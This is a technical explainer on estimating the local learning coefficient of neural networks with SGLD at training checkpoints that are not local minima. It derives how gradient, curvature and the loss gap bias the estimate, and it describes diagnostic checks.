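# Learning coefficient estimates at training checkpoints that are not local minima

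## What the learning coefficient measures and why its definition needs a minimum

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a number that describes the shape of a neural network's loss around one setting of its parameters. The lower the LLC, the larger the share of small parameter changes that barely affect the network's performance. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings produce the same predictions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted Watanabe's global quantity to the neighborhood of a single setting and gave a method for estimating it in networks with millions of parameters.

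Much of the interest in the LLC comes from estimating it at checkpoints saved during training and plotting the estimates against training time. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for a language model of about three million parameters in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They used plateaus in the curve to divide training into five stages, most of which coincided with recognizable changes in the model, such as the appearance of attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats this as the central empirical result of its research programme, but adds that the evidence is largely retrospective and that nobody has yet used such a curve to predict a transition.

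The theory defines the LLC at a local minimum of the loss, but a checkpoint from the middle of training is almost never a local minimum. The loss still slopes downward there, which is why training is still making progress. The estimation formula nevertheless gives a number for any parameters, and judging that number requires knowing where the definition relies on the minimum.

### Loss, slope and curvature

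Training adjusts a network's parameters, a list of d numbers written w. The loss is the average, over the data, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. The population loss L(w) averages over everything the data source could produce. People can compute only the empirical loss Lₙ(w), which averages over n actual examples.

The gradient ∇L(w) is the vector of first derivatives of the loss, and gradient descent moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The Hessian is the d × d matrix of second derivatives, and its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. A local minimum is a point w* with no lower loss nearby. The gradient is zero there and no eigenvalue of the Hessian is negative. The gradient is also zero at saddle points, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, so a zero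 gradient does not guarantee a local minimum.

### The volume law

Take a local minimum w* and a closed ball around it, small enough that the loss inside never drops below L(w*). For a tolerance ε > 0, let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where L(w) − L(w*) < ε. As the tolerance goes to zero, this volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant, λ is a rational number and m is a positive integer. The exponent λ is the LLC, and m is its multiplicity. Lau and colleagues offer a reading in bits: when m = 1, each halving of an already small tolerance takes λ further bits to specify the parameters that still satisfy it.

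The simplest case is a regular minimum, where the loss curves upward in all d directions. In suitable coordinates, the excess loss is a₁w₁² + … + a_d w_d² with every aᵢ positive. The set with excess below ε is an ellipsoid with half-axes √(ε/aᵢ), so its volume is a constant times ε^(d/2). Therefore λ = d/2 and m = 1. The curvatures aᵢ affect only the constant c, so multiplying them all by 100 doesn't change λ. This is why Hoogland and colleagues warn against treating the LLC as a measure of basin width.

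If one direction is flat, as with excess loss w₁² + w₂² in three dimensions, the low-loss set is a thin cylinder with cross-section πε and a length that does not depend on ε. Its volume is proportional to ε, so the exponent is 1, with each curved direction contributing 1/2 and w₃ contributing nothing. A theorem in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) generalizes this by showing that λ = k/2 with multiplicity 1 if the model's output responds to exactly k independent directions at every nearby solution. A direction can also be partly flat. For example, if the loss rises as w⁴ along a direction, the excess loss stays below ε over a range whose width is proportional to ε^(1/4), and that direction contributes 1/4.

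The third case, u²v², does not split into separate directions at all. It is the loss of about the smallest network with two layers, one weight in each, when the right output is always zero: the network computes uvx, and its squared error is proportional to u²v². Every point on either axis is a minimum, and the two lines cross at the origin. On the square where u and v run from −1 to 1, the condition u²v² < ε means |uv| < √ε, and integrating gives

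V(ε) = 2√ε log(1/ε) + 4√ε

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The Hessian at the origin is the zero matrix, which on its own would suggest that nothing matters there. The logarithm is also slow to fade. Between ε = 10⁻⁴ and ε = 10⁻⁶ the area shrinks by a factor of 7.1, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.43, where a pure square-root law would give a factor of 10. The LLC belongs to the limit, and any measurement takes place some way short of it.

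### Why the exponent counts as complexity

Bayesian statistics weighs a region of parameter space by how well all of it, taken together, explains the data. The local free energy F is minus the logarithm of that weight, so a region with low F holds more of the posterior probability. For a neighborhood of a local minimum, Watanabe's formula is

F = nLₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a bounded remainder.

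The volume law explains the second term. With n examples, parameters whose excess loss is well under 1/n are practically indistinguishable from w*. The region's weight is therefore about e^(−nL(w*)) times V(1/n), and V(1/n) shrinks as n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm turns n^(−λ) into λ log n.

In a regular model, λ log n becomes (d/2) log n, the penalty on parameter count in the classical Bayesian information criterion. The LLC measures complexity in the sense that it replaces half the parameter count. A basin with higher loss can therefore have lower free energy if its λ is smaller. Suppose one basin has loss 0.50 and λ = 10, and another has loss 0.49 and λ = 30. The first has the lower free energy until 0.01n exceeds 20 log n, at about 20,000 examples, after which the second does.

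This reading has two limits. First, the complexity is relative to the model. Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model in which the identity function has coefficient 1/2 and a random lookup table has 1/16, because the loss is extremely flat around the table's parameter value. Second, the formula is a theorem about Bayesian inference. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

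### The estimator

Nobody can measure a volume in a million dimensions directly. The standard method draws random parameters near the checkpoint w* and records how much worse their loss is. The draws come from the localized posterior,

p(w) ∝ exp{ −nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² }

which favors low loss through its first term and closeness to w* through its second. The product nβ is the inverse temperature, and raising it keeps the samples at lower loss. The localization strength γ sets how tightly the Gaussian penalty holds them to the checkpoint. The LLC estimate is

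λ̂ = nβ ( E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*) )

where E denotes the average over the samples. The subtracted value Lₙ(w*) is the reference loss.

This recovers the exponent if we ignore the Gaussian penalty and assume V(ε) = cε^λ. The density of volume at excess loss ε is then proportional to ε^(λ−1), and the posterior multiplies it by e^(−nβε), so the excess loss of the samples follows a gamma distribution with shape λ and rate nβ. Its mean is λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. When the multiplicity exceeds 1, the estimate is somewhat low. For u²v² on the square above, the exact average at nβ = 72,000 gives 0.42.

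Watanabe sets β to 1/log n, and Imai's *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) explains why. By the mean value theorem, there is exactly one β at which the average of the total loss nLₙ equals the free energy, and Watanabe proved in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) that this β approaches 1/log n as the data grow. For a million examples, this makes nβ about 72,000. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) points out that constant multiples of 1/log n also give valid estimates, and practitioners now use values well away from the original because samplers behave better at higher temperatures (smaller β).

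These theorems concern a posterior confined to a bounded region. The Gaussian penalty replaces the boundary, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture that it yields the same coefficient under suitable conditions on γ.

The samples themselves come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting from w*, each step is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (η/2) [ nβ ∇Lₘ(wₜ) + γ (wₜ − w*) ] + √η ξₜ

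where η is the step size, Lₘ is the loss on a small random batch of m examples (here m is a batch size, not the multiplicity), and ξₜ is a fresh vector of standard Gaussian noise. The first term in the bracket pulls toward lower loss, the second pulls back to the checkpoint, and the noise spreads the samples out. Users discard an initial stretch of steps, the burn-in, and average the loss over the rest.

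### Tests against known values

Checking the estimator requires models whose exact learning coefficient is known, and there are few. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives only upper bounds for three-layer networks with general smooth activation functions. The main exception is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another with no nonlinearity between them. The function it computes is simple, but many sets of matrices have the same product, so its minima are highly degenerate. Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for its learning coefficient in 2024.

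*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) tested the estimator against that formula on networks of six sizes, from about a thousand to 100 million parameters, with 54 to 100 random networks at each size. Furman and Lau generated each dataset from the network being tested, so its parameters were a global minimum. They ran SGLD for 10,000 to 50,000 steps with γ = 1, and the estimates used only the last tenth of those steps. The estimates followed the exact values across the whole range of sizes, including when Furman and Lau first trained each network by gradient descent and estimated at the point where training ended. On a small nonlinear network, SGLD also agreed with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset at every step.

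One weakness in this comparison is that Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient among all global minima, while the tests measured the coefficient at a randomly chosen one, so the formula gave only a lower bound on the right answer. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) fixes this by constructing parameters whose own coefficient can be computed. Plain SGLD did less well in these tests. Its estimates were accurate at typical minima but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones, and at the step sizes where its average error was close to zero, a significant fraction of runs diverged. A variant that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, as the RMSProp optimizer does, tolerated a wider range of step sizes, though its estimates were too high at typical minima. It also ranked pairs of networks more accurately, which matters more than absolute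 accuracy when interpreting a curve.

No theorem explains this success. The known convergence guarantees for SGLD assume that the gradient of the loss grows at most linearly in the weights. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than that. For ordinary nonlinear networks, there is no exact value to compare with. Lau and colleagues obtained estimates around 1,000 for a network of 1.9 million parameters trained on handwritten digits, while a regular model of that size would have a coefficient of about 930,000. Sampling error of the kind seen in deep linear networks is far too small to explain this gap, but there is no independent check on the figure of 1,000.

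All the deep linear tests took place at a global minimum or at the end of a long training run. They are good evidence that the method works where the theory applies, but they provide very little information about a checkpoint where the loss is still falling.

### Where the definition uses the minimum

Hitchcock and Hoogland list the conditions on the neighborhood of w*. It must be bounded, L(w*) must be the lowest loss in it, and no other point in it with equally low loss may have a smaller coefficient than w*. The last condition matters even when w* is a minimum. For the loss u²v⁴, the point u = 0, v = 0.01 is a minimum with coefficient 1/2. But any ball around it that reaches the line v = 0 contains minima with coefficient 1/4, and the volume law on that ball gives 1/4.

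All of the mathematics above requires w* to have the lowest loss in the region, and this is the condition that fails in mid-training. Watanabe's proof integrates the excess loss L(w) − L(w*) raised to arbitrary powers, which makes sense only if the excess is never negative. The volume law describes how the low-loss set shrinks toward the set where the excess is zero, so the loss on that set must be the lowest in the region. The gamma distribution behind the estimator also covers only non-negative values.

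Suppose instead that the loss has a nonzero gradient g at w*. Close to w*, the loss is approximately L(w*) + g·(w − w*), so the points with lower loss than w* fill about half of any small ball around it. These points satisfy L(w) − L(w*) < ε for every positive ε. As ε shrinks to 0, V(ε) therefore approaches roughly half the volume of the ball, and because this limit is a positive constant, the exponent is 0.

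The volume-scaling exponent is 0 at any point with a nonzero gradient, for any loss in any number of dimensions, so it carries no information about degeneracy there. For example, the loss w₁² + w₂² has λ = 1 at its minimum. At the point (1, 0), about 49% of the area of a ball of radius 0.1 has lower loss than the center. That area is counted however small ε is, so the exponent is 0. Counting only points whose loss lies within ε of L(w*) on either side does not help, because those points form a thin slab of thickness 2ε/‖g‖, where g is the gradient, and the exponent is then always 1, whatever the degeneracy. The exponent is also 0 at some saddle points, even though the gradient there is zero. For u² − v², exactly half of every ball around the origin has lower loss than the center.

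The estimator still returns a number at a checkpoint that is not a local minimum, because it uses a finite temperature and a Gaussian penalty instead of taking the limit in the definition. Its samples can drift to lower loss than the checkpoint, which lowers the estimate and can make it negative, although a true LLC is always positive. Lau and colleagues list negative values as a symptom of a checkpoint that is not near a minimum. A positive value does not show that the checkpoint is near one, because slope and curvature both affect the estimate, in proportions that the next section derives.

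Hoogland and colleagues state that their checkpoints violate the theory's conditions. They obtained stable estimates throughout training once the localization was strong enough, and they were surprised that the procedure works at all far from a minimum. Chen and Murfet partly explain this by noting that the estimates are insensitive to fine detail in the data distribution, so a checkpoint may count as a minimum for a coarser version of the task. Hoogland and colleagues leave the general question open, but suggest that the procedure may be measuring a different loss, for which the current parameters are a critical point.

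## What the estimator returns on a slope

If the loss is locally quadratic, the LLC estimate has an exact formula with two parts. One depends on the curvature of the loss around the checkpoint and the other on the gradient there.

In practice, it is hard to rule out that a checkpoint is on a slope. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated a separate coefficient for each attention head of a transformer. They list as a limitation that there is no clear way to check whether a checkpoint is a local minimum. Weight decay, adaptive optimizers and the learning-rate schedule can all leave a run at points where the gradient of the loss is not zero.

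### A quadratic loss, one direction at a time

Write a for the inverse temperature nβ, and let x be the distance moved from the checkpoint along one eigenvector of the Hessian. To second order, the loss along that line is

L(w*) + gx + ½hx²

where g is the component of the gradient in that direction and h is the curvature. The eigenvectors are perpendicular, so the total change in loss is a sum of such terms, one per direction, and so is the Gaussian penalty. The localized posterior is then a product of independent one-dimensional distributions, and the LLC estimate is a sum of one contribution per direction.

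Along a single direction the density is proportional to exp{−a(gx + ½hx²) − ½γx²}. As long as ah + γ is positive, this is a Gaussian, and completing the square gives it mean −ag/(ah + γ) and variance 1/(ah + γ). The average of gx is g times the mean. The average of ½hx² is ½h times the sum of the squared mean and the variance. Adding the two and multiplying by a gives the contribution of the direction:

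ah / (2(ah + γ)) − a²g²(ah + 2γ) / (2(ah + γ)²)

The first part is the curvature term, and the second, including its minus sign, is the slope term. Cai (2026) derives the same result in matrix form in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*.

At a minimum, g is zero and only the curvature term remains. In each direction, this term rises from 0 toward 1/2 as the curvature h grows, and it equals 1/4 when h = γ/a. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) point out in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that the sum of these terms is half the effective number of parameters that David MacKay introduced for Bayesian models in 1992. At a quadratic minimum, the estimate is therefore a soft count of the directions with curvature above γ/a, a threshold chosen by the person running the sampler, with each direction counting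 for up to one half.

The slope term is never positive, because the draws drift downhill. It is easiest to see for a loss with no curvature at all. The penalty then stops the drift at an average distance of ag/γ, where the loss is lower by ag²/γ. Multiplying by a and summing over directions gives an estimate of

−a²‖g‖²/γ

as Cai also shows. The number depends on the gradient and on two settings of the sampler. A linear loss has no degeneracy to measure, and yet the estimate can take any negative value, depending on the settings.

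The worked values use a = 30 and mostly γ = 300, close to what Hoogland and colleagues used for their language models (nβ of about 22, and γ between 100 and 300).

| Curvature h | Gradient g | Localization γ | Curvature term | Slope term | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 300 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0 | 300 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1 | 300 | 0.45 | −0.15 | 0.31 |
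| 10 | 1 | 300 | 0.25 | −1.125 | −0.875 |
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| −5 | 0 | 300 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −900 | −900 |

The same gradient lowers the estimate by 0.15 in a steep direction, 1.125 in a moderate one and 3 in a flat one. In a steep direction the loss soon turns upward and stops the drift, whereas in a flat one only the penalty stops it. A slope therefore distorts the estimate most in flat directions, which are the ones an LLC estimate is meant to detect.

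The last row should not be taken literally. With γ = 1, the draws would drift 30 units along the slope and the loss would fall by 30, which no real network's loss could do. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, cannot go below zero, so an LLC estimate based on it cannot be lower than −nβL(w*). For a checkpoint with loss 3, that floor is −90 at this temperature. If the linear prediction is far below the floor, the draws have gone well beyond the region where the loss is linear.

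The chain also needs time to drift. In a flat direction, the slope and the penalty balance after roughly 2/(ηγ) steps, where η is the step size. With η = 0.001, that is about 7 steps for γ = 300 and about 2,000 for γ = 1. A 200-step chain started on the flat slope with γ = 1 would give an estimate of about −44 if all its steps counted, and a longer chain would give a lower one. So when localization is weak, chain length is a third setting that affects the estimate on a slope.

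### The loss gap

If every direction curves upward, then as γ shrinks to zero, each curvature term rises to 1/2 and each slope term approaches −ag²/(2h). The quantity g²/(2h) is the checkpoint's height above the bottom of the parabola in that direction. These heights sum to the loss gap ΔL, so the estimate summed over all d directions approaches d/2 − aΔL, where d/2 is the LLC of the minimum below.

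The same relation holds for basins that are not parabolas. Let L_min be the lowest loss in the basin that the sampler can reach. Adding and subtracting it in the estimator gives, with no approximation,

λ̂ = nβ(E[Lₙ(w)] − L_min) − nβ(Lₙ(w*) − L_min)

The first part is what the estimator would return if the reference loss were the loss at the bottom. If the chain has settled in the basin and the penalty is weak, this is approximately the LLC of the minimum, by the same argument with the gamma distribution that justifies the estimator in the first place. The second part is nβ times the loss gap. Hence

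λ̂ ≈ λ(minimum) − nβΔL

The estimate is roughly the learning coefficient λ of the basin below the checkpoint, minus nβ times the gap between the checkpoint's loss and the loss at the bottom of the basin. The sampler moves down into the basin, and its draws settle at a loss about λ/(nβ) above the bottom. The estimate is positive only if the draws have a higher loss than the checkpoint, so the gap has to be smaller than about λ/(nβ).

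The effect of a given gap on the estimate is proportional to nβ. At nβ = 30, a gap of 0.01 lowers the estimate by 0.3. At Watanabe's nβ = n/log n, with a million examples, the same gap at the same checkpoint lowers it by about 724. Watanabe's choice has the best theoretical support at a minimum, but it is poorly suited to a slope, because it can turn a loss difference too small to notice on a training curve into a shift larger than the coefficient.

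The gap can also affect comparisons between heads. Wang and colleagues do not trust the absolute values of their estimates, but they have reason to believe that a head with a higher estimate also has a higher true coefficient. For a single head, the relevant gap is how much the sampler can reduce the loss by changing that head's weights alone, which can differ between heads. Suppose two heads have coefficients 20 and 30, with gaps of 0.1 and 0.5. At nβ = 30, the formula gives estimates of 17 and 15, which reverses the order. It is reasonable to trust the order where the gaps are small or similar, but neither condition can be assumed mid-training.

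With a penalty of ordinary strength the draws get only part of the way down. Along a direction with positive curvature, their average position covers a fraction s = ah/(ah + γ) of the distance to the bottom. Written in terms of s, the contribution of the direction becomes

s/2 − aΔL · s(2 − s)

where ΔL is now the gap along that direction alone. Halfway down a parabola, three quarters of the gap is already gone. This is the row of the table with h = 10 and g = 1, where the gap is 0.05, s is 1/2, and the slope term is 30 × 0.05 × 0.75 = 1.125 in size.

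Raising γ to hold the draws closer to the checkpoint does not turn a direction's negative contribution positive. The slope and curvature terms both shrink, but the slope term shrinks more slowly, so its size relative to the curvature term grows from 2aΔL under a weak penalty to 4aΔL under a strong one.

Raising γ can help when there are many directions, because the penalty dominates in the shallow ones first. For example, at γ = 1 a steep direction with h = 100 and zero gradient contributes 0.5, and a flat direction with a gradient of 0.1 contributes −9, so the estimate is −8.5. At γ = 300 they contribute 0.45 and −0.03, and the estimate is 0.42. This may be much of the reason why strong localization stabilized the estimates of Hoogland and colleagues. It is a simpler explanation than their suggestion that the procedure measures some other potential with a critical point at the checkpoint,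 although the two are compatible. However, a strong penalty also suppresses the curvature terms of shallow directions, so a direction of modest curvature counts for almost as little as an exactly flat one.

Chen and Murfet encounter the same trade-off in theory. They prove that an SGLD chain stays close to a second chain whose gradients come from a coarser version of the data. But the theorem requires γ to exceed nβ times a bound on how fast the gradient changes, and hence nβ times the largest curvature. It therefore covers only settings where the penalty outweighs the loss in every direction. In the quadratic approximation, this means that s is below 1/2 in every direction and that no direction contributes more than 1/4.

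### Saddle directions

The derivation does not need h to be positive. If the loss curves downward along a direction, the curvature term is negative, because the draws spread out toward lower loss on both sides. With h = −5 and no gradient, the contribution is −150/300 = −0.5, as in the table. A saddle point can therefore produce a negative estimate even where the gradient is zero, and we cannot tell from the estimate alone whether curvature or a gradient made it negative. At the same settings, a thousand directions with curvature of only −0.1 contribute about −5 in total.

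Upward and downward curvatures of equal size do not cancel. For the saddle u² − v², where the curvatures are 2 and −2, the contributions to the estimate at a = 30 and γ = 300 are 0.083 and −0.125. The draws travel farther in the falling direction because the loss pushes them out and only the penalty holds them in, whereas both hold them in along the rising direction.

As h falls toward −γ/a, which is −10 at these settings, the contribution becomes arbitrarily negative. A direction with h = −9 contributes −4.5, and one with h = −9.9 contributes −49.5. At −10 and below, ah + γ is no longer positive, and the quadratic approximation gives no estimate because its "Gaussian" has infinite mass far from the checkpoint. Cai warns that the penalty does not make the quadratic approximation valid in this range, even though the localized posterior of the real loss may be well behaved. A real chain moves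 outward until the loss curves up again, and the estimate depends on the landscape there.

This threshold depends on temperature as strongly as the loss gap does. With γ still at 300 and nβ at 72,000, its value for a million examples, the threshold is about −0.004. If any direction has a stronger downward curvature than that, the draws will leave the region where derivatives at the checkpoint describe the loss.

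### What the sign of an estimate shows

A negative estimate is never a negative learning coefficient. It means only that the draws had a lower average loss than the checkpoint.

Cai trained five small networks on the MNIST handwritten digits with plain gradient descent on random batches, and ran the sampler at every epoch with nβ = 10,000. The penalty let each weight move by about the size of a typical weight. Averaged over the five networks, the standard estimate was −15,513 at initialization and −3,161 after one epoch. It crossed zero between epochs 8 and 9 and reached 373 at epoch 100.

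Dividing by nβ converts these estimates back into differences in loss. At initialization the training loss was 2.30, the same as guessing at random among ten digits, and the sampler's draws had an average loss of 0.75. One full epoch of training brought the networks to 0.79. In effect, the sampler trained the network, and the estimate of −15,513 mostly measures how much there was to learn. For this reason, Cai calls the quantity a response at a finite scale and reserves the term "LLC estimate" for local minima. The shrinking gap between the checkpoint's loss and the average loss of the draws accounts for nearly all of the curve's rise from very negative values to a few hundred, although the rise may look like growing complexity.

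A negative estimate is not quite enough to conclude that a checkpoint is not a minimum. Barajas-Solano (2026), in *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, draws this conclusion for networks trained to satisfy a differential equation, and there it is probably right, since the small and negative values came early in training. But a chain can also start at a point with zero gradient and leave for a lower basin nearby. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Their model is an autoencoder with six inputs and two hidden units, and they proved that several of its parameter settings are critical points. At critical points with high loss, some SGLD chains dropped into a region of lower loss and the estimates were negative.

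Chen and colleagues fixed this by choosing a step size for each group of critical points, down to a hundredth of the size they used at the lowest-loss points, and by discarding any chain with more than 5% of its draws below the starting loss. The remaining chains gave 7.7, 9.9 and 9.0 at the three points where the theoretical coefficients are 7, 8.5 and 8.5. The filter is sensible when the starting point is known from theory to be critical. On an ordinary checkpoint it would be misleading, because it would discard most of the chains that could produce a negative estimate and so remove the evidence of a slope.

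A positive estimate does not show that a checkpoint is near a local minimum. At epoch 9 of Cai's runs, the estimate was already about 15, but the training loss was 0.236 and would still fall by 93%. The estimate had turned positive because the checkpoint's loss had fallen below the level at which the draws settled. By the loss-gap formula, a smaller nβ should have raised that level and made the estimate turn positive at an earlier epoch, without bringing any checkpoint closer to a minimum.

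Barajas-Solano's runs show that the choice of loss scale can rule out a clearly negative estimate in advance. The loss is the squared error in the differential equation divided by 2σ², where σ is a noise level that the user picks. With σ = 0.01 the estimates were often negative, so Barajas-Solano rejected that value and used σ = 1, which makes the loss 10,000 times smaller. The estimates at late checkpoints were then consistently about 9.5, for a network of 20,601 parameters. With 256 evaluation points, nβ is about 46. One finished network had a squared error of 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, and because the loss cannot be negative, its estimate could not have fallen below about −0.0004, however steep the slope. The estimate of 9.5 may well describe the region these networks reached, and its stability across initializations is some evidence that it does, but its positive sign is no evidence that they had reached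 a minimum.

### Where the quadratic approximation fails

The decomposition into slope and curvature uses only first and second derivatives, which at some points do not determine the LLC. At the origin of u²v², the gradient and the Hessian are both zero, so the quadratic formula gives 0 for all settings, while the LLC is 1/2. Cai worked out the exact value of the estimator for this loss with the Gaussian penalty centered on the origin. At a = 30 and γ = 300 it is about 0.0003, which is close to the quadratic formula's prediction but far from the LLC. The estimate reflects the singularity only when γ² is far below 8a. With a = 10,000 and γ = 0.25, it is about 0.43.

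The loss-gap formula is more robust. Cai's own sampling runs on u²v² placed the center of the penalty at u = v = 0.2, which is not a minimum. One of the two curvatures there is −0.08, so at a = 10,000 the quadratic approximation breaks down completely. The average loss of the draws above the valley floor is nevertheless well defined, and multiplied by a it equals 0.43. The center lies 0.0016 above the floor. Taking the loss at the center as the reference, as one would at a checkpoint, subtracts 10,000 × 0.0016 = 16 and gives an estimate of −15.6. That is the coefficient of the valley, as seen at this temperature, less the recovered loss. (Cai avoids the subtraction by using the variance of the sampled loss, which needs no reference but picks up a slope contribution of its own, with a positive sign.)

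In less extreme cases, the formula still holds but needs corrections. Ji and colleagues expand the average loss around a trained network in powers of the perturbation size. The cubic terms cancel when opposite perturbations are equally likely, so the first correction to the quadratic approximation is fourth order. On a slope, the draws concentrate on the downhill side, so the cubic terms no longer cancel and also affect the estimate.

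The most practical failure is that draws leave the checkpoint's neighborhood. Ji and colleagues studied Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters and 154 published training checkpoints. They measured the loss as the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes the checkpoint an exact minimum with no slope. Even so, SGLD with standard localization moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. An average over such draws describes a different set of networks from those near the checkpoint. When they made the localization strong enough to preserve the predictions, the draws followed the Gaussian penalty and the loss had no visible influence on them.

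The quadratic formula shows what is left in that second regime. When γ is much larger than ah in every direction, the estimate reduces to

(a/γ) · (½ tr H − a‖g‖²)

where tr H is the sum of all the curvatures. At a minimum this is the average curvature under another name, the very quantity that the LLC was supposed to improve on. On a slope it is positive only if the total curvature exceeds 2a times the squared length of the gradient. Raising γ further changes the size of the estimate and never its sign. Ji and colleagues escaped the dilemma by perturbing one attention head or layer component at a time and rejecting draws outside an explicit region where predictions stay the same.

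## Checking how far a checkpoint is from a minimum

If a checkpoint is not at a minimum, its LLC estimate is lowered by roughly nβ times the loss gap between the checkpoint and a nearby minimum. This gap is unknown in advance, but five checks give partial information about it. The first needs only a pass through the data and the last needs several complete sampling runs, so it makes sense to start with the checks that take the least compute.

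An invented checkpoint helps show what each check can detect. Its loss is exactly quadratic, with curvature 100 and zero gradient in 40 directions, and curvature 1 and gradient 0.2 in one more. The checkpoint's loss is therefore 0.02 above the loss at the minimum, which has an LLC of 20.5.

### The gradient on the full data

The gradient norms that training code logs usually come from single batches, and late in training they mostly measure noise. For a batch of m examples, the squared norm is on average ‖g‖² + tr Σ/m, where g is the full-data gradient and Σ is the covariance of the gradients of individual examples. Suppose the noise in a batch of 100 has a norm of 3. The logged norm would be about 3.01 at the example checkpoint and 3.00 at the minimum below it. Even in an average over 22,500 examples, the noise would be as large as g. Averaging the dot product of the gradients of two separate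 batches over many pairs takes less compute. The expected value of this dot product is ‖g‖², because the noise in the two batches is independent.

A loss curve can look flat at a checkpoint that is not a minimum, because each training step is mostly random when the full gradient is much smaller than the batch noise. The noise averages out over many steps but the gradient does not, so a sampler will still drift downhill.

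The gradient norm gives a useful bound on the slope term in the quadratic approximation. If no direction curves downward, the term's size is at most (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, which is its value when the curvature is zero. At nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the bound for the invented checkpoint is 0.12 and the actual slope term is 0.10. When the bound is far below the estimate, the gradient has little effect on the estimate at those settings. A large bound doesn't show that the effect is large. At γ = 1 the bound is 36, but the actual slope term is 0.6, because even a curvature of 1 limits the drift much more than the penalty does. The norm also doesn't show whether the gradient points along a direction of high or low curvature, and it is zero at saddle points as well as at minima.

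A single gradient norm measurement may also be unrepresentative. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) tracked the gradient norm of a 15-million-parameter transformer through training, for a different purpose, and found it noisy. Measuring several neighboring checkpoints is safer.

### The sampler's loss trace

A loss trace plots the loss at each step of the sampler. According to Hitchcock and colleagues, the loss in a healthy trace rises above its value at the checkpoint and then fluctuates around a stable mean. They reject sampler settings if the trace has large spikes, never levels off or is strongly autocorrelated, or if independent chains level off at different values. After finding one setting that passed at several checkpoints, they used it at every checkpoint and inspected the traces again.

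A trace that falls below the checkpoint's loss means the chain is moving downhill, as in the first epochs of Cai's MNIST runs. The fall often happens during burn-in, in which case a plot of only the retained draws would look flat. The plot should therefore include the burn-in and a horizontal line at the checkpoint's loss. Lau and colleagues warn that a slow rise can also indicate a significant underestimate of the learning coefficient, because the chain has not finished spreading out.

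On some slopes, the chain's loss rises and then falls. The chain settles within a few steps in steep directions, which raises the loss, but takes much longer to move downhill in shallow ones. If the chain stops before the fall becomes visible, the loss trace looks normal.

The acceptance probability is one of two common measures of sampler quality that don't help detect slopes. Lau and colleagues recommend computing it from the Metropolis-adjusted version of the sampler, as a measure of each step's numerical error, and keeping it between 0.9 and 0.95. (Their printed advice swaps the corrections for values above and below this range. A low value means too much error and calls for a smaller step size.) But on an exactly linear loss with exact gradients and no penalty, this probability is 1 at every step size, even as the chain moves downhill.

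The other measure is agreement between chains, which the Gelman–Rubin statistic assesses by comparing the spread between chains with the spread within them. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) tried 25 combinations of step size and γ and kept only those with a statistic of at most 1.10 at two checkpoints, one before and one after the network learned to generalize. Chains that start at the same checkpoint and move down the same slope also agree closely, so a low value doesn't show that the checkpoint is near a minimum.

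### The lowest loss the chain visits

If the chain finds parameters with a lower full-data loss than the checkpoint, the difference is a lower bound on the gap between the checkpoint's loss and the lowest loss the sampler can reach, which may be in a neighboring basin.

The values in the trace are usually batch losses, and the minimum of many noisy values is too low. If the batch loss at fixed parameters has a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest of 1,000 values will be about 0.16 too low. Recomputing the loss of the lowest few draws on the full data fixes this. Cai points out a similar problem with the variance of the sampled loss, which mixes real differences between draws with noise from evaluating each draw on a different batch.

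The opposite error, missing a real gap, is harder to avoid. At nβ = 30, draws around the invented checkpoint have a loss about 0.68 above the bottom of the basin, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The checkpoint is only 0.02 above the bottom, so in practice no draw will have a lower loss than the checkpoint. A chain can reveal only gaps of about λ/(nβ) or more, because thermal noise hides smaller ones. A simple way around this is to take small full-data gradient steps from the checkpoint, without noise, and measure how far the loss falls. This also gives only a lower bound on the gap, since shallow directions take a long time to descend.

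The toy-model study by Chen and colleagues, in which some chains fell from known critical points into a lower-loss state, shows how much judgment this check can involve. The negative estimates came from training runs, where they used one set of sampler settings because they couldn't predict which critical points a run would visit. For the known critical points, they tuned the step size by hand for each group of three points with similar loss, until most chains in the group passed their 5% filter.

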